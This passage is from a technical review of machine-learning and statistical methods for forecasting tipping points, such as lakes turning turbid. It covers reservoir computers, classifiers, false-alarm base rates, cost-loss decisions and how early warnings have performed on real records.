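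The mix of transitions and null series in the training set also affects what the output means. Researchers usually train on equal numbers of each, but in most places and years no transition is coming. Suppose a classifier trained this way gives a lake a 90% probability of transition, and that this is accurate for the training mix. If only one lake in a hundred is approaching a transition, the probability for that lake is about 8%. Dylewsky and colleagues acknowledge that their network is likely to raise too many alarms for this reason. They advise reading its output as a probability that holds only if the system is susceptible to critical transitions.

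### What a probability of 1 means

Classifiers sometimes give a probability of 1 long before a transition, and Du Plessis and colleagues find it unclear what this means when future conditions can still change. If the phosphorus in a lake rises nine tenths of the way to the threshold and then stops, the record up to that day matches that of a lake where phosphorus keeps rising. No method can predict from that record alone which lake will tip. In the 2021 training library, every run that moved towards a bifurcation went on to reach it, so the classifier would probably give both lakes a probability close to 1. This output is best read as meaning that the lake resembles systems that tipped after conditions kept changing in the same direction.

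One response is to predict a quantity that doesn't depend on the future, such as the present distance to the threshold, which TipPFN estimates. TipPFN measures this distance relative to the safe conditions at which a simulation began, so a value of 0.5 means halfway between those conditions and the threshold. Because a real lake has no agreed starting point, a manager can't use the estimate to work out how much more phosphorus the lake can take. Zhuge and colleagues instead give their network the values of the control parameter along with the record, and train it to predict the value at which the system will tip.

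## Learned models that predict when a transition comes and what follows

A classifier takes a record and outputs a probability, such as an 80% chance of a fold. It can't predict what would happen to a lake with 10% more phosphorus, because the record contains no such conditions. A learned model of the dynamics can at least produce an estimate. It predicts the next reading from the present one, and feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a simulation of any length. If the control parameter is also an input, an analyst can set it to a value the real system has never reached and see whether the simulated system collapses.

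### A reservoir with an input for the control parameter

Most of this work uses reservoir computing. A reservoir is a network of a few hundred to a few thousand simple units with random connections that never change. The measured variables drive the network, and training adjusts only the weights that turn the network's state into a prediction. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, added an input for the control parameter p. At each step,

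$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\tanh\left[A\,h_t + W_{\text{in}}\,u_t + W_p\,(p+p_0)\right], \qquad \hat u_{t+1} = W_{\text{out}}\,h_{t+1}$$

Here u is the list of measured values, û is the prediction and h is the state of all the units. The random matrices A, W_in and W_p contain the connections among the units and the connections to them from the measured variables and the control parameter. The constant α sets how quickly the units respond, and p₀ is an offset. The procedure has three steps:

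1. Record the system at several safe values of p, often just three, and drive the reservoir with each record and its value of p.
2. Choose W_out so that the predictions match the readings that actually followed. This is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and it takes seconds.
3. Disconnect the measurements, feed the predictions back in, and raise p step by step until the simulated system collapses.

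Changing p shifts the total input to every unit, so the reservoir's behaviour changes smoothly with p. Training at several values of p links those changes to changes in the real system.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on chaotic systems, including a model food chain in which the control parameter is the amount of the basic resource that the environment can support. Below 0.99976, the three populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above it, they fluctuate in much the same way for a while, and then the predator dies out. After training at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, 500 reservoirs predicted a threshold of 0.9997 ± 0.0004. Just past the threshold, they predicted an average of 1,350 time units before extinction, and the true figure was 1,330. Predicting the time to extinction is especially useful because an ordinary analysis of the fluctuations of a system in this state gives no sign that it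 will collapse.

For a model of light in an optical cavity, the reservoirs predicted a threshold of 1.00 ± 0.01; the true value was 1.0027. The highest training value was 0.97, so the uncertainty was about a third of the distance from there to the true threshold. For the food chain, it was 4% of the corresponding distance. Kong and colleagues averaged over hundreds of reservoirs because individual ones made large errors. The errors grew when the training values were further from the threshold. *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) explains the method's success using dynamical systems theory, but it too assumes that the analyst supplies the control parameter.

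### A clock in place of the control parameter

Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, replaced the control parameter with a signal that rises linearly with time. The reservoir can then learn how the dynamics drift without data on what causes the drift. They also added random samples of the reservoir's training errors to its predictions, so that the simulated future contained noise.

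Patel and Ott tested this on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, as a drifting parameter took the system from regular oscillation to chaos. In one run, the parameter had risen by up to 8 units when the training record ended and had to rise about 4 more to reach the transition. The reservoir predicted the switch to chaos somewhat late, but it then reproduced the right range of behaviour, although it had never received chaotic data. In another run, the parameter had risen by at most 0.1 and had to rise about 0.4 more, and the reservoir wrongly predicted that regular oscillation would continue indefinitely. The prediction succeeded when they added noise to the system itself, because the random pushes gave the reservoir data on how the system behaves slightly off its usual path.

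The method failed on a hysteretic transition, the kind that shallow lakes undergo. In this test, the Lorenz system stayed near a steady state until an abrupt Hopf bifurcation sent it into chaos far from that state. The reservoir could not predict this from data alone. It succeeded only when combined with a version of the equations that was too inaccurate to make useful predictions on its own. Patel and Ott suspect that data from before a transition will usually be enough to predict what follows only if the transition has no hysteresis. If so, data from a clear lake would not usually be enough to predict how murky the lake will become.

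### Predicting the date of a shift from a steady state

Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, tried to predict only when such a shift would happen. A chaotic system visits many states, so its data contain much information about its dynamics. Data from a noiseless system at rest contain only the resting point, which countless equations share. Panahi and colleagues therefore relied on noise to supply the missing information. They gave the reservoir the future path of the control parameter and took the time when its output turned erratic as the predicted date of collapse. The reservoir can't predict the state after the collapse because its training data contain nothing about that state.

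Panahi and colleagues tested this on ten simulated records from a one-variable fold model of Atlantic temperature. Training data ended in 2022, and the true collapses came between 2054 and 2070. The average predictions missed by only 1.5 years, which is better than should be possible. The ten records apparently differ only in their random disturbances, and with this model's parameters the system recovers from a disturbance in about five months. It should therefore be impossible to tell from data before 2022 whether a run will collapse in 2054 or 2070, yet the predicted and true dates had a correlation of 0.96. Either the records differed in some other way, or later data influenced the reservoirs. The reservoirs' settings were tuned on data from before the collapse, which may have included years after 2022.

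### Measuring the stability of a trained reservoir

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, need neither the control parameter nor a model that works beyond the threshold. They train a new reservoir on each window of the record, let it run on its own predictions and calculate how stable it is. The measure depends on what the system is doing:

| Behaviour before the transition | Measure | Critical value |
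|---|---|---|
| Steady state | Real part of the leading eigenvalue | 0 |
| Regular cycle | Size of the largest Floquet multiplier | 1 |
| Chaos | Largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate | 0 |

For a steady state, a search routine finds the reservoir's resting point h*. The eigenvalue then comes from the matrix

$$J = \gamma\left\{-I + \text{diag}\left[1-\tanh^2(\tilde A h^* + \tilde b)\right]\tilde A\right\}, \qquad \tilde A = A + W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$$

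where γ sets the reservoir's speed, I is the identity matrix and b̃ collects the constant inputs. Li and colleagues show that the leading eigenvalue of J equals that of the real system under two conditions: the output must reproduce the system's state exactly, and the reservoir's slowest direction must affect the output. The second condition matters because a reservoir with hundreds of units has hundreds of eigenvalues, most of which have nothing to do with the lake or climate under study.

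To predict a date, Li and colleagues fit a low-order polynomial to the trend in the measure and extend it to the critical value. They tested this on simulated fold, period-doubling, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, with the lead time running from the moment of the forecast to the transition. Each system had its own maximum lead time, beyond which the extrapolated date was no longer accurate. (Their pitchfork equation contains a constant term that turns the bifurcation into a fold, so the tests cover three types, not four.)

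A polynomial doesn't match the way the eigenvalue approaches zero at a fold. Suppose the fold is 100 years away, the control parameter changes steadily and the analyst knows every eigenvalue exactly. A quadratic through the values for years 0, 25 and 50 reaches zero in year 133. In year 80, a quadratic through the values for years 0, 40 and 80 reaches zero in year 121, so the analyst would expect 41 more years when only 20 remain. Li and colleagues attribute late forecasts mainly to noise that tips the system early, but the choice of curve would make them late even without noise. Squaring the eigenvalue before extending the trend would remove this error for a fold.

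Chaotic systems provide less of a trend to extrapolate. When the Lorenz system returned from chaos to a steady state, the true Lyapunov exponent dropped suddenly to zero at the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest issuing a warning when the exponent falls to a set value above zero, such as 0.8 for this system and 0.06 for an equation that describes unstable flame fronts. These values differ so much that nobody could choose one in advance for a system that had never tipped.

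On eight real records, the method's AUC was the highest or close to it, but the tests included no null series. Li and colleagues labelled the last stretch before each transition as the warning period and everything earlier as safe, so any measure that drifts steadily in the right direction would score well. They also used only the eigenvalue on real data and have not yet established how well the method works for rate-induced tipping.

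In the flame-front equation, they compared their method with a reservoir that had no input for the control parameter. That reservoir kept predicting regular motion and missed the change to chaos. The comparison is weak evidence for the stability measures because Patel and Ott's reservoir had predicted the same transition with only a clock.

### Predicting the threshold directly

Zhuge and colleagues built a network that predicts the tipping value from the record and the control parameter, without simulating the future. It needs only one variable and takes up to 500 readings, which can be unevenly spaced. They trained it on 300,000 records from random two-variable equations like those behind the 2021 classifier. Conditions changed at different speeds in different records, so the network could learn how rapid change delays tipping.

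They measure accuracy by the relative error,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|\hat\mu_c - \mu_c|}{|\mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_c|}$$

where μ_c is the true threshold, μ̂_c is the forecast and μ_end is the value of the control parameter when the record ends. If phosphorus in a lake stands at 0.15 milligrams per litre and the threshold is 0.20, a forecast of 0.21 has an error of 20%. This is stricter than dividing by the threshold itself, which would give 5%.

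The network's mean error was about 9% on six models from ecology and climate science. A simpler network without the convolutional layer had a mean error of 23%. The full network also had a lower mean error than the older methods at every starting value of the control parameter. Those methods estimate the autocorrelation or the dynamical eigenvalue and extend its trend to the critical value. Zhuge and colleagues tried a straight line and a quadratic and kept whichever came closer to the true critical value, which favoured the older methods. But neither curve has the right shape for a fold, so part of the network's advantage may come from a poor choice of curve.

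Errors were even smaller on three systems outside the simulated models: 3.8% for cyanobacteria under increasing light, 4.3% for a heated air duct, and 4.8% for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in a detailed climate model. The network beat the older methods in most cases on the last two systems.

The network appears to rely on how the restoring rate falls. Zhuge and colleagues trained one version on abrupt pitchfork bifurcations and another on smooth ones, and both did about equally well on a smooth pitchfork. The two types of bifurcation differ in their cubic term, but the restoring rate depends on the control parameter in the same way in both.

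In every training record, a threshold lay ahead, at most twice as far as the control parameter had already moved. The network will therefore predict a threshold even for a lake that has none. Zhuge and colleagues call the output meaningless in that case and advise first using a classifier to establish that a transition is coming. If the classifier gave a false alarm, the network would then predict a precise value for a threshold that doesn't exist.

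### Transformers and pretrained models

Reservoirs are small and old-fashioned by current machine-learning standards. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested whether a transformer could also predict collapse. They trained both kinds of network at three safe values of the control parameter, checked that each could predict several cycles ahead, and then raised the parameter until the predicted system collapsed. For each system, they trained 50 networks of each kind and started each network from 20 stretches of data. The table adds the relative error of the average predicted threshold, calculated using the formula above with the highest training value as μ_end.

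| System | Transformer: runs predicting collapse | Transformer: relative error | Reservoir: runs predicting collapse | Reservoir: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 38% | 1,500% | 100% | 1% |
| Voltage in a power grid | 0.1% | 79,000% | 100% | about 20% at most |
| Optical cavity | 0% | none predicted | 100% | 14% |
| Flame fronts | 30% | 14% | 94% | 6% |

Zhai and colleagues' figures show transformers predicting some collapses in the first three systems, although their text says this never happened. In the food chain, however, the predicted collapses came at parameter values far beyond the real threshold. The transformers also used about a million readings, while the reservoirs used between 1,000 and 10,000. Training the transformers at 21 to 31 parameter values instead of three did not help much, and neither did making them smaller or larger.

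They also tested two pretrained models on the food chain without further training. PANDA, trained on more than 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, predicted several cycles accurately. Over longer periods it could not reproduce the chaos, even under safe conditions. Its forecasts can also drift towards a constant value, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a collapse. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, was less accurate in the short term and also failed to reproduce the chaos or anticipate the collapse.

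Zhai and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A reservoir is itself a dynamical system, with an internal state that evolves from step to step. During training, this state comes to track the state of the real system, and a change in the control parameter can destroy the reservoir's chaotic motion just as it destroys the real system's. A transformer computes the next value from a finite window of past values, so it can predict well under safe conditions by learning which patterns usually follow which. It may then treat the control parameter as slightly altering the size or speed of the oscillations.

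The lack of an internal state can't be the whole explanation. In delay embedding, a window of past values can contain the system's full state, and a transformer that runs on its own predictions is also a dynamical system, with the window as its state. The training task probably matters as well. Zhuge and colleagues got good results when they replaced their network with a transformer, and TipPFN is also a transformer. Both of these transformers were trained on thousands of systems with known thresholds, whereas those in this test were trained on only one system under safe conditions.

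### Networks with many parts

Power grids, food webs and groups of connected lakes have many more variables than the systems in most of these tests. Zhuge and colleagues' method became less accurate when they tried it on a network with ten variables. Delay embedding requires filters that cover more than twice as many readings as the system has variables, and conditions may change noticeably over that many readings. Li and colleagues leave networks to future work. Reservoir computers have worked on somewhat larger systems: Patel and Ott's flame-front simulation had 64 grid points, and Panahi and colleagues tested networks of plants and pollinators.

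Graph neural networks are designed for systems like these, and researchers have begun to use them to predict tipping. They apply the same learned rule to every node of a network, for example

$$x_i(t+1) = F\Big(x_i(t),\ \sum_j w_{ij}\,G\big(x_i(t),x_j(t)\big),\ p\Big)$$

where xᵢ is the state of node i, w_ij is the strength of its link to node j, and training determines the functions F and G. The number of constants to learn does not grow with the number of nodes, and a record from 100 lakes gives 100 examples of the same rule. If some of those lakes have already turned turbid, the data also cover the far side of the threshold, which a record from one clear lake cannot do. The cost is that an analyst usually needs to know the links and has to assume that all the lakes follow the same rule. If one lake is much deeper than the others, the rule learned from them may put its threshold in the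 wrong place.

### Is the control parameter known, and is extrapolation safe?

Predicting when a shift will happen still requires a forecast of the control parameter. With phosphorus at 0.15 milligrams per litre and a threshold of 0.20, the lake is 25 years from the shift if phosphorus rises by 0.002 a year, and 50 years from it if phosphorus rises by 0.001. Patel and Ott's clock relies on the drift continuing in the way the reservoir computer has learned, and extending a trend in an eigenvalue relies on the same assumption.

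Panahi and colleagues state that their method depends on a known path for the control parameter. For the real Atlantic, they took that path from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's 2023 study. The two forecasts of a collapse are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Any error in the path shifts the predicted date and, because the reservoir receives the path during training, also distorts the learned relationship between the parameter and the dynamics.

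Extrapolation is risky even with a perfectly measured parameter. In the fold equation dx/dt = r − x², the restoring rate is 2√r, which gives 2, 1.8 and 1.6 at r = 1, 0.81 and 0.64. The straight line 1 + r gives 2, 1.81 and 1.64, so it stays within 2.5% of the true rate over the training range. But the line reaches zero at r = −1 instead of r = 0, so an analyst who relied on it would expect the system to survive well past its real threshold. By the formula for the error in an estimated variance, measuring the variance to within 2.5% takes a window of about 3,200 recovery times, or more than 250 years for a lake that recovers in a month.

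A reservoir can also predict a false collapse because it is operating outside its training range. In one of their tests, Patel and Ott excluded just under 5% of the predictions because they grew without limit. *RC Prediction* (2026), a software package for these reservoirs, includes criteria for distinguishing a physical collapse from this kind of numerical failure. It also reports how long each simulation ran, since a system that survives a short simulation might still collapse in a longer one.

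Panahi and colleagues checked for false collapses by running their reservoirs at parameter values on the safe side of the training range, and none of 500 trials collapsed. This shows that the reservoirs don't predict collapse everywhere outside the training range, but extrapolation is easier in that direction because the system becomes more stable. A harder test would train reservoirs on a system that slows down and then recovers without tipping, such as the earlier example dx/dt = h − 0.1x − x³, using only data from h between −1 and −0.3. The real system passes smoothly through h = 0, so any collapse the reservoirs predicted there would be a false alarm.

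## Lead time, false alarms and the decision to act

The claim "this lake is losing stability" is hard to prove wrong, because a lake that has stayed clear for twenty years could still turn turbid later. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore ask for forecasts with a finite horizon, such as "the lake will turn turbid within ten years". A horizon also limits how far the analyst has to extend a trend and lets managers compare the costs of acting and waiting over that period.

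### From an indicator to a forecast

The forecast must define the event so that everyone can later agree on whether it happened. Du Plessis and colleagues count a shift as under way once a measured quantity, usually the system's rate of change, passes a set threshold. For a lake, the threshold might be losing half its clarity within a year.

Next comes a score. The one they describe uses the square of the restoring rate, k², which falls in a straight line before a fold if the control parameter changes steadily. The analyst fits a line to recent estimates and reads off its value at the end of the horizon:

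$$C = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta$$

Here β₀ is the current value of k², β₁ is its change per year and Δ is the horizon in years. An alarm goes out if C is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose k² is now 0.5 and falls by 0.04 a year. C is then 0.1 for a ten-year horizon and −0.1 for a fifteen-year one. With a threshold of 0, only the fifteen-year forecast triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 0.2, both do.

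A persistence rule guards against one-off errors by requiring several crossings in a row before an alarm. Masuda requires three. If a stable system crossed the alarm level by chance in 5% of checks, and the checks were independent, at least one crossing in 100 checks would be almost certain, but the chance of three in a row would be about 1%. The real benefit is smaller because overlapping windows make the checks dependent. The rule also delays the alarm. In Masuda's example run, the first of the three crossings came two levels before the alarm, so waiting for confirmation used up about a quarter of the remaining distance.

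Finally, analysts have to convert the score into a probability. They can take many simulated or past systems with a similar score and calculate the share that shifted within the horizon, provided that shifts are as common among them as in the real world. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that errors enter when analysts assemble the record, estimate stability and extend the trend. Statistical methods can express much of the resulting uncertainty as a range, but analysts have no accepted way to calculate the chance that the underlying assumptions are wrong. A forecast of "a 20% chance within ten years" therefore holds only if the assumed kind of threshold exists and conditions keep changing as they have.

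### How far a trend can be extended

Du Plessis and colleagues review other people's results and report no numerical tests of their own. The simulations behind their advice on horizons come from Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. Their basic system is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 3x - x^3 + \lambda + \text{noise}$$

and its lower state vanishes in a fold when the control parameter λ reaches 2. In 1,000 runs, λ rose smoothly from 0 to either 1, which is safe, or 3. For each combination of forecast date and horizon, the researchers compared 100 runs that tipped within the horizon with 100 that did not. The score above separated the two groups well when the forecast came shortly before the threshold and the horizon was short. Its AUC dropped quickly for earlier forecasts and longer horizons, even though the system had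 one variable, weak white noise and the right type of bifurcation.

They then broke the assumptions one at a time. When λ rose to a peak of 1.5 or 2.5 and came back down, the score performed much worse, and for early forecasts it could lose all skill, because a line fitted during the rise contains no information about the turn. In another test, they added a second variable that recovered at a nearly constant rate. That variable had the slowest recovery in the system until about 30 time units before the threshold, so the leading eigenvalue showed almost no trend until then.

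k² also follows a straight line only close to the fold. In the basic system, k² is 36 at λ = 0 and 16.3 at λ = 1, and a line through those two exact values reaches zero at λ = 1.83 instead of at the fold, λ = 2. A system with several thresholds is even harder to forecast, because a trend measured before a small first shift is not a reliable guide to a larger second one.

The worst results came from cascades, in which a slow system tips and pushes a faster one over its own threshold, as a collapsing ice sheet might do to an ocean current. Forecasts for the fast system kept some skill if the slow system had influenced it all along, but did no better than chance if that influence changed only while the slow system was tipping. In the second case, a warning was possible only during the slow system's collapse, even if the original change in conditions had taken decades.

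### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a method detects 80% of approaching shifts and gives false alarms in 10% of stable systems. Managers apply it to 1,000 lakes, of which 50 are approaching a shift. They get 40 true alarms and, from the 950 stable lakes, 95 false ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are right. The result depends heavily on how common approaching shifts are:

| Systems approaching a shift | Alarms that are right | Risk when there is no alarm |
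|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

Most studies test methods on equal numbers of transitions and null series, which corresponds to the first row. For 90% of alarms to be correct in the third row, a method would need a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, and showing this takes more than 600 null series without a false alarm. Masuda's 100 runs per system without a false alarm are consistent with a rate as high as 3%. At that rate, about a third of the alarms would be false even if the method missed no shifts.

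The AUC is the same in every row because it compares transitions with null series regardless of how many there are of each. It also averages over alarm levels. This method detects 80% of shifts with 10% false alarms, and joining that point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.85. A method that detected 70% of shifts with no false alarms would also have an AUC of 0.85, but all of its alarms would be right.

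Du Plessis and colleagues warn that AUC can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, and they recommend informedness, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. But informedness is also the same in every row here, at 0.7, so it doesn't solve this problem. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting the share of alarms that are correct against the share of events detected. That plot changes with the base rate, so it is useful only if the test set's base rate is realistic.

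Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, write the same calculation in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the signal} = \frac{P(\text{signal if a shift is coming})}{P(\text{signal if not})} \times \text{odds before}$$

For the lakes, the odds are 8 × 5/95, or 0.42, which is again a probability of 30%. They also use the formula to show how a statistically significant trend can be evidence against tipping. In their illustration, which uses hypothetical numbers, a record has a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which random fluctuations alone would rarely produce. But in a simple ocean model, that value was about five times as likely before a smooth change as before an abrupt one. If experts had put the odds of an abrupt change at one to two, a probability of 33%, the signal would lower that probability to 9%.

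Once the forecast horizon has passed, anyone can check the probabilities. One test is calibration, which means that about 30% of the lakes given a 30% chance should have shifted. But if 5% of all lakes shift, a forecaster who gave every lake 5% would be perfectly calibrated and of no help. The Brier score also reflects how well a forecast tells lakes apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a shift, 0 for none), so lower is better. The uniform forecast scores 0.0475, while a forecast of 30% after an alarm and 1.2% without one scores 0.038. Du Plessis and colleagues concede that for real climate tipping, nobody can establish reliability this way in advance, so tests have to use simulations that include both outcomes.

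### When to act

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. If protection costs C and prevents a loss L, acting costs C for certain, while waiting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. So it pays to act when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose that preventing a lake's collapse would save 1 million euros. After an alarm, the probability of collapse is 30%, so the expected saving is 300,000 euros. A measure that costs 100,000 euros is then worthwhile, and one that costs 500,000 is not. Without an alarm, the probability is still 1.2% and the expected saving 12,000 euros, so managers should take a measure that costs 10,000 euros even if there is no alarm. The warning changes the decision only for measures that cost between about 12,000 and 300,000 euros. Du Plessis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a useful action costs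 nothing and no warning system is needed.

L includes only the loss that action would avert, so if a measure works only half the time, the probability needed to justify it doubles. C should include the damage a false alarm does to the credibility of later warnings, a concern Rietkerk and colleagues also raise.

The same rule determines the best alarm level. The next table shows the average cost per lake, in thousands of euros, for three alarm levels of one hypothetical method. As before, 5% of lakes are approaching a shift, and action always works.

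| Policy | Shifts detected | False-alarm rate | Action costs 20 | Action costs 100 | Action costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alarm | 50% | 2% | 26 | 29 | **47** |
| Medium alarm | 80% | 10% | 13 | **24** | 78 |
| Loose alarm | 95% | 30% | **9** | 36 | 169 |
| Never act | | | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always act | | | 20 | 100 | 500 |

The less it costs to act, the looser the alarm should be. Moving from the strict to the medium level adds 91 alarms per 1,000 lakes, of which 15 are right, so the move is worthwhile only if C/L is below 16%. A common way to choose the level is to take the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect detection with no false alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues call this optimal but add that one can also weigh costs. This method would select the medium alarm in all three columns, and in the last column that alarm would be worse than having no warning system.

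Users with different costs therefore need different alarm levels, and Du Plessis and colleagues suggest a "dashboard" tuned for each user. Publishing a probability serves much the same purpose, since each user can compare it with their own cost-loss ratio (C/L). In weather forecasting, probabilities greatly widen the range of users who benefit. According to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single day-ahead forecast of extreme values had value only for users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56, while probabilities from an ensemble of forecasts had value from 0.01 to 0.89. *GenCast* (2023), also on AI weather forecasting, notes that setting the alarm level equal to C/L is best only when the probabilities are calibrated. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of transitions and null series therefore need their probabilities corrected first.

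Published estimates of value can also overstate a method's usefulness. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the highest value that any tested alarm level would have achieved at each cost ratio, and states that this is a potential value. A manager has to choose the level beforehand, so may get less.

Decision-makers may take more risks when a warning system gives no alarm, according to a theoretical model in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025). The lake example shows how this can be rational. If action costs 30,000 euros, managers without a warning system should protect every lake, because the 5% risk exceeds the 3% ratio. With the medium alarm, they would protect only the 135 lakes in 1,000 that have alarms. This would cut the average cost from 30,000 to 14,000 euros,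 but 10 lakes that would have been safe without the warning system would collapse. The alarm level should lie between the one that saves the most money and the one that reduces the risk most, according to the University of Augsburg's summary of the study, *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*.

### Lead times that measure different things

The decision rule assumes that there is still time to act. The lead times reported for different methods are of limited help here, because many of them aren't times:

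| Method | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, in a fold model fitted to sea temperatures (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen) | Rise detectable about 60 years ahead | Time to the threshold |
| Scalar indicators, whole-lake experiment (Carpenter and colleagues) | More than a year | Time to the end of the shift |
| TIPMOC (Masuda) | Alarm at 2.702, threshold at 3.079 | Distance in the control parameter |
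| Dynamical eigenvalue (Grziwotz and colleagues) | Values from the last 300 readings | Number of readings |
| 2021 classifier (Bury and colleagues) | Tested on the 60% to 80% stretch | Share of the record |
| TipPFN, power grid (Sevinchan and colleagues) | About two minutes | Time to visible failure |
| Reservoir with a control parameter (Kong and colleagues) | Trained up to 0.99, threshold at 0.99976 | Distance in the control parameter |
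| Reservoir, simulated Atlantic (Panahi and colleagues) | 32 to 48 years | Time, with future conditions given |
| Reservoir stability, simulations (Li and colleagues) | A different maximum for each system | Number of readings |
| Reservoir stability, real records (Li and colleagues) | Final 30% of values count as the warning period | Share of the record |

Converting one measure of lead time into another takes information that the studies often lack. Masuda's alarm came with 12% of the distance to the threshold remaining. At a steady pace, that would be 12 years if the whole approach took a century, or about 14 months if it took a decade. Lead time stated as a share of the record depends on when monitoring began. The last fifth of a lake's 50-year record is ten years, but it would be four years if monitoring had started 30 years later.

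Even two lead times given in years may not be comparable. An analyst can lengthen any method's lead time by lowering the alarm threshold, but this can also produce more false alarms, so a lead time means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Lead time also depends on how the indicator is dated. Li and colleagues assign each value to the midpoint of its window, although it cannot be calculated until the window ends. A lead time counted from the midpoint would therefore be half a window too long.

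A fair comparison would test every method at the same horizons and false-alarm rate, using only past data, and report the share of shifts each one detected five, ten and twenty years ahead. None of the figures in the table comes from such a test.

### The time an intervention needs

Du Plessis and colleagues divide the time needed to respond to a warning into the time to reach a decision and the time for the action to take effect. Suppose a lake authority needs two years to agree on a plan, five to build a treatment plant and three for the lake to flush out enough phosphorus. If phosphorus is rising by 0.002 milligrams per litre a year towards a threshold of 0.20, the alarm has to come by the time it reaches 0.18. If it is rising by 0.005 a year, the alarm has to come by 0.15. A method that reliably gave an alarm at 0.17 would be early enough at the slower rate but four years too late at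 the faster one. Both cases need extra margin, because a storm could tip the lake before phosphorus reaches the threshold.

A late response can occasionally still prevent a shift, because a system may survive a brief crossing of its threshold if conditions reverse quickly enough. Du Plessis and colleagues call this a safe overshoot. Adaptation can help even after prevention has become impossible, because it reduces the damage from a shift, for example by connecting a town to another water supply. A warning can also come too early for adaptation, since measures taken decades ahead may cost more than they save.

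Acting on an alarm makes the forecast harder to check. If the authority cuts phosphorus after an alarm and the lake stays clear, the cut may have prevented a shift, or the alarm may have been false. The intervention can also disturb the indicators, because a policy that improves one measure of stability may worsen another.

To help prevent a shift, a forecast must look at least as far ahead as the response takes to work. If that takes ten years from the alarm, a five-year forecast is too short, however accurate it is. But in simulations by Ashwin and colleagues, forecast skill fell as the horizon grew. If trends in the lake can be extended reliably for only six years, the authority should either shorten its response, perhaps by designing the treatment plant before any alarm, or decide on protection without waiting for one.

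## How warnings have performed on real records

Published studies make early warnings look reliable. In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied early-warning indicators to real data, using 65 different indicators in all. The results were positive in 67.8% of the papers, mixed in 24.7%, inconclusive in 4.8% and negative in 3.4%.

A paper counted as positive if it reported a warning. The 67.8% is therefore closer to a detection rate than a measure of skill, because a study of one collapse counts as positive even if the same indicator also rises in systems that never collapse. Of the 65 indicators, 44 appeared in only one paper each. The least-used indicators did best, with mostly positive results, while variance and autocorrelation, the most used, had results of every kind.

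Dakos and colleagues themselves advise caution. Most of the researchers knew beforehand that a transition had happened. Journals prefer positive results, and many of the studies covered simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions. The papers also used different statistical tests and significance levels, so researchers could have chosen those that gave a positive result. Dakos and colleagues say it is unclear how often this happened.

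A warning method can look reliable on past records because researchers can choose its indicators and settings after the events. *Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves* tested 1.38 million combinations of indicators and settings on seven waves of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. Of these, 40,720 gave at least one correct warning for every wave, and a paper that reported only one of them would look like a perfect success. Even one of the best combinations had an average lead time of 5.4 days, and its warning for one wave came a week late.

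### Studying only the collapses

Studying only systems that collapsed can also bias a result. Boettiger and Hastings illustrated this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) with 266 simulated crashes that happened by chance.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 lakes, all of them stable. A run of freak storms tips 20 of them.

| Outcome | Lakes | Lakes with a rising indicator |
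|---|---|---|
| Turned turbid by chance | 20 | 14 |
| Stayed clear | 980 | 196 |

A researcher who studies only the collapses finds a warning before 70% of them, similar to the survey's score, even though only 7% of the 210 lakes with a rising indicator turned turbid. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the 70% as the probability that a lake with a rising indicator is losing stability, when that probability is zero in this example.

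According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, variability rose before every known crash in the financial markets studied, but it also rose strongly seven other times and no crash followed.

Choosing systems before anyone knows their fate avoids selection bias, but the results may take years to check. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning in either bird species. What the populations do next will show whether that result was correct or a missed warning.

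### Experiments in laboratories and whole lakes

Experiments give an answer sooner, because researchers can choose the system, push it towards a threshold and leave a similar one alone for comparison. In the best-known laboratory experiments, researchers diluted yeast increasingly heavily, exposed cyanobacteria to stronger light and cut the food of water fleas. Critical slowing down appeared before the populations collapsed. Dakos and colleagues regard such work mostly as proof of principle. It shows that the effect exists in living systems, but the effect can still go undetected in a short record, as in Boettiger and Hastings's test on the water fleas. Dakos and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two stressors acting together produced contradictory signals, even though each alone would have produced similar signals.

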